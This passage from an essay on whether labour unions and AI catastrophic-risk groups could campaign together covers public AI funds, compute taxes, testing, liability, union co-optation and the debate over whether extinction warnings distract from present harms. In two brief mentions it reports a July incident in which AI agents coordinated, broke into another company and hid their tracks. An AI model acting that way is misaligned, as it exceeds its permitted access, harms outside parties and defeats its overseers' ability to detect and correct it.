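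Taxes and public ownership raise a harder problem. In June 2026 Sanders introduced a bill to create a public investment fund, paid for by a one-time tax on the stock of the largest AI companies. Schneier on Security's *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Important* (2026) instead proposes a tax on AI computation, so that the public shares in the profits and the companies bear more of their energy and environmental costs. Either measure could support people whose jobs disappear, but the two have opposite effects on the politics of slowing AI down.

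A tax on computation gives companies a mild reason to do less of it. A public fund that holds AI shares makes voters part-owners of the companies. Suppose the fund held $2 trillion in shares on behalf of 100 million households, or $20,000 each. If a pause on advanced AI cut the shares' value by 30 per cent, each household would lose $6,000, and people who had been indifferent to the pause would have a reason to vote against it. A fund with voting shares might press the companies to take fewer risks, but its managers would also answer to households that wanted higher returns.

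Something like this is happening without a fund. Mills Rodrigo observes that AI companies' valuations are supporting the stock market, so much of union workers' financial future depends on AI's success, whatever their unions think of it. A union pension fund with shares in a chip manufacturer would lose money if the union's campaign succeeded.

### Testing, liability and whistleblowers

Outside testing has wider support among politicians than a ban. A House discussion draft would formally establish a federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the Commerce Department and provide for independent organisations to verify companies' safety work, according to *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*, a summary from Trahan's House office. In September 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed an order to speed up a state law on independent oversight of AI companies. Trump has resisted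 greater oversight, which puts him at odds with Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Musk.

Safety testing does little to protect jobs. A test of whether a model can help someone design a virus does not show how many paralegals it will replace. A model that passes may replace them sooner, because law firms will trust it more. The two groups' interests overlap mainly where a bad system endangers both staff and the public, as with the untested hospital AI that National Nurses United complains about.

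Liability has a similar gap. It makes a company pay for the damage its product does, but a person who loses a job to a cheaper method usually has no legal claim against whoever invented it. Liability also deters catastrophic risk too little, because a company worth $1 trillion that causes $10 trillion of damage can pay only a tenth of it.

Whistleblower protection would not take work from either group's members, and unions have long sought to protect employees from retaliation. It might also let people such as Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic before he spoke out about the risk of human extinction, report dangers and keep their jobs. But insiders can report only what they know, and according to Sanders's office, OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover what its agents had done in July. Whistleblower protection is also a modest demand, more likely to keep the two groups' lobbyists working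 together than to draw crowds to protests.

### The case for a coalition

The case for a coalition between the two groups rests on three premises:

1. Both groups want AI to advance more slowly.
2. Each group has something that the other lacks.
3. Neither group's cause weakens the other's.

If all three are true, each group should get more from a joint campaign than from campaigning separately.

Both groups want slower AI, but "slower" can refer to how fast laboratories train more capable systems or to how fast employers adopt the ones on sale. A laboratory could train its next model even if every union in the country blocked adoption of the current one. Slower adoption might reduce the laboratory's income and so its research. But investors pay for much of that research in the hope of later profits, and having fewer customers would free computing power for experiments. Slower adoption could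 therefore either slow research or speed it up.

A pause on training would likewise leave employers free to use existing models, which many have barely begun to adopt. The two demands overlap only for the most capable systems, which threaten both jobs and human control. That makes superintelligence the most natural joint target, although the AFL-CIO's convention resolution does not mention it.

Catastrophic-risk groups need a more popular issue. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people and found that risks to jobs and to children had the greatest potential to mobilise them. Extinction did worst in every demographic group. But the test measured only people's reactions, and in the petition experiment a warning about job losses did not make people more willing to sign. Unions can offer more than a popular issue, since they have members, dues and, in some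 workplaces, the power to stop work.

The catastrophic-risk groups can offer money from donors and researchers who know the technology and sometimes work for the companies concerned. Like climate activists, they also have a demand that no single employer can satisfy.

But the unions best able to stop the AI industry are the construction unions, which are using their strength to help it. The workers most exposed to AI mostly have no union. A coalition would therefore gain less from organised labour than you would expect from the size of the AFL-CIO, unless unions started to recruit in offices.

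### What happens when one partner can be paid

Even a union that contributes a lot to the coalition may leave it. Unions exist partly to get members paid for accepting new machines, and members would rightly complain if their leaders refused a good offer to please an ally. No company can make a similar offer to someone who expects superintelligence to kill their children. If the coalition began to succeed, AI companies could therefore try to split it by offering the unions such a deal.

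The payment could be a training partnership, an agreement to use union labour or a share in AI's profits rather than cash, and some unions already have the first two. A union could accept without betraying anyone, because it could honestly say it had won what it joined the campaign for.

Supporters of a coalition can reply that unions cannot bargain away a broad ban firm by firm. A film studio that wants to use AI-generated actors can ask its actors' union for consent and pay for it, but a company cannot make a forbidden system legal by paying its staff to consent. The law would also bind competitors, so the company would have less reason to fear falling behind. On this view, the catastrophic-risk advocates should want unions to campaign for a law rather than for contracts, and the unions would lose little, since the ban would leave them free to bargain over everything else.

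This reply is more convincing once a ban exists than before. While Congress is still debating, a company can offer a union something to stay neutral, and politicians can offer a substitute, as Roosevelt did for the thirty-hour week. Even after a ban passes, a later Congress could repeal it, as Australia repealed its carbon price. The pause in the Sanders and Casar bill is more open to bargaining than the ban because it ends when a government department writes its rules, and companies and unions would both lobby over those rules.

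### Does talk of extinction distract from present harm?

Critics on the left often argue that warnings of extinction from AI weaken efforts to address the harm it already does. In 2021 Lee Vinsel, who studies science and technology, coined the term "criti-hype" for criticism that exaggerates a technology's power and so benefits the companies that sell it. The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna apply the idea to AI. In Scientific American in 2023 they argued that its real threats were existing ones, such as wrongful arrests, surveillance, discrimination in housing and health care, and management software that cheats workers of wages. Their 2025 book, *The AI Con*, presents warnings of extinction as a scam and AI as elaborate autocomplete.

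The British writer Richard Seymour argues in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) that when insiders warn that their product could end humanity, they are also claiming that their work matters more than anything else and deserves unprecedented investment. A week later, Branko Marcetic argued in Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026) that the damage from AI is already visible, so nobody needs to wait for a catastrophe.

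The critique of criti-hype is awkward for the labour side as well. The publisher's description of Bender and Hanna's book dismisses both the idea that AI will replace everyone's job and the idea that it will take over the world. If warnings of extinction help AI companies attract investors, warnings of mass unemployment help them even more, because employers can see in them how much they could save on wages. A union that fully accepted the critique would have to campaign on surveillance, pay and working conditions instead of the disappearance of work.

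Phillips (2026), in *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk*, replied to this camp from within the left. He conceded that many predictions of doom had failed, including those about overpopulation and black holes created by a particle accelerator, but argued that past false alarms don't rule out a real danger. He also pointed out that many people who want stronger precautions have no stake in the industry, such as the governor of the Bank of England, who has warned of systemic risk to banks. Readers can also think extinction is unlikely and still accept that advanced AI is far more dangerous than the critics allow.

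Phillips has the stronger argument. The idea that warnings about AI are a sales pitch doesn't explain well why a researcher would give up a job at an AI company to make them. Coxon's resignation shows only that he was sincere, but the July incident is evidence about the systems themselves. Agents that coordinate, break into another company and hide their tracks are dangerous whether or not "autocomplete" describes how they work. Seymour may still be right that some executives find the talk of extinction useful.

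*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions the claim that discussing existential risk distracts from AI's present harms. The claim assumes that this discussion increases hype and investment, which in turn draw attention away from those harms. The paper argues that ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the investment, that the investment then made people worry more about existential risk, and that more investment need not reduce concern about present harms. It accepts, however, that executives who resist regulation while promising to regulate themselves could distract from those harms.

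Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the claim on the public in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, 9,300 in the United States and 1,500 in Britain. Three groups read five news headlines with short introductions. One group read about AI as a threat to humanity, another about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and the third about benefits. A control group read no headlines. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines to sound like The New York Times so that the writing style was the same across groups.

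People then rated different harms from AI. The table shows how much the headlines about existential risk changed those ratings compared with the control group. An asterisk marks results that stayed significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests. Without the correction, about three of their 69 preregistered hypotheses would pass the usual threshold by chance even if the headlines had no effect.

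| What people rated | Earlier experiment | Repeat in June 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (scale of 1 to 5) | +0.28* | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18* | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines made people more worried about catastrophe without consistently making them less worried about anything else. The only sign of distraction, the fall of 0.42 in the last row, narrowly missed significance after the correction and disappeared when Hoes and Gilardi repeated the test with more people. Participants in all groups thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones, and counted job losses among the most pressing.

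The paper's title is a little stronger than its results, which did not find distraction but do not rule out a small amount. The experiments also measured concern just after people had read a few headlines. Organisations with limited budgets and legislators with limited time cannot simply attend to both concerns at once. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, makes the same reservation and cites an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential policy agendas can hide documented harms. The AI Now Institute's *A Roadmap for Action* blames prominent accounts of AI risk, including existential risk, for the public's poor understanding of how far the industry's interests conflict with those of working people.

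Sanders's record is a small piece of evidence against the view that talk of extinction displaces concern about jobs. Within six months he proposed the data-centre moratorium, the public fund and the ban on superintelligence. But he is one unusually committed senator, and Congress has passed none of the three proposals.

Demands about jobs could also weaken the coalition by driving off people who fear catastrophe. Republicans are part of it, and Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) notes that Sanders and Steve Bannon have found common cause against data centres. Few Republicans would join a campaign for stronger union rights, and the declaration would probably have fewer conservative signatories if it had called for the PRO Act.
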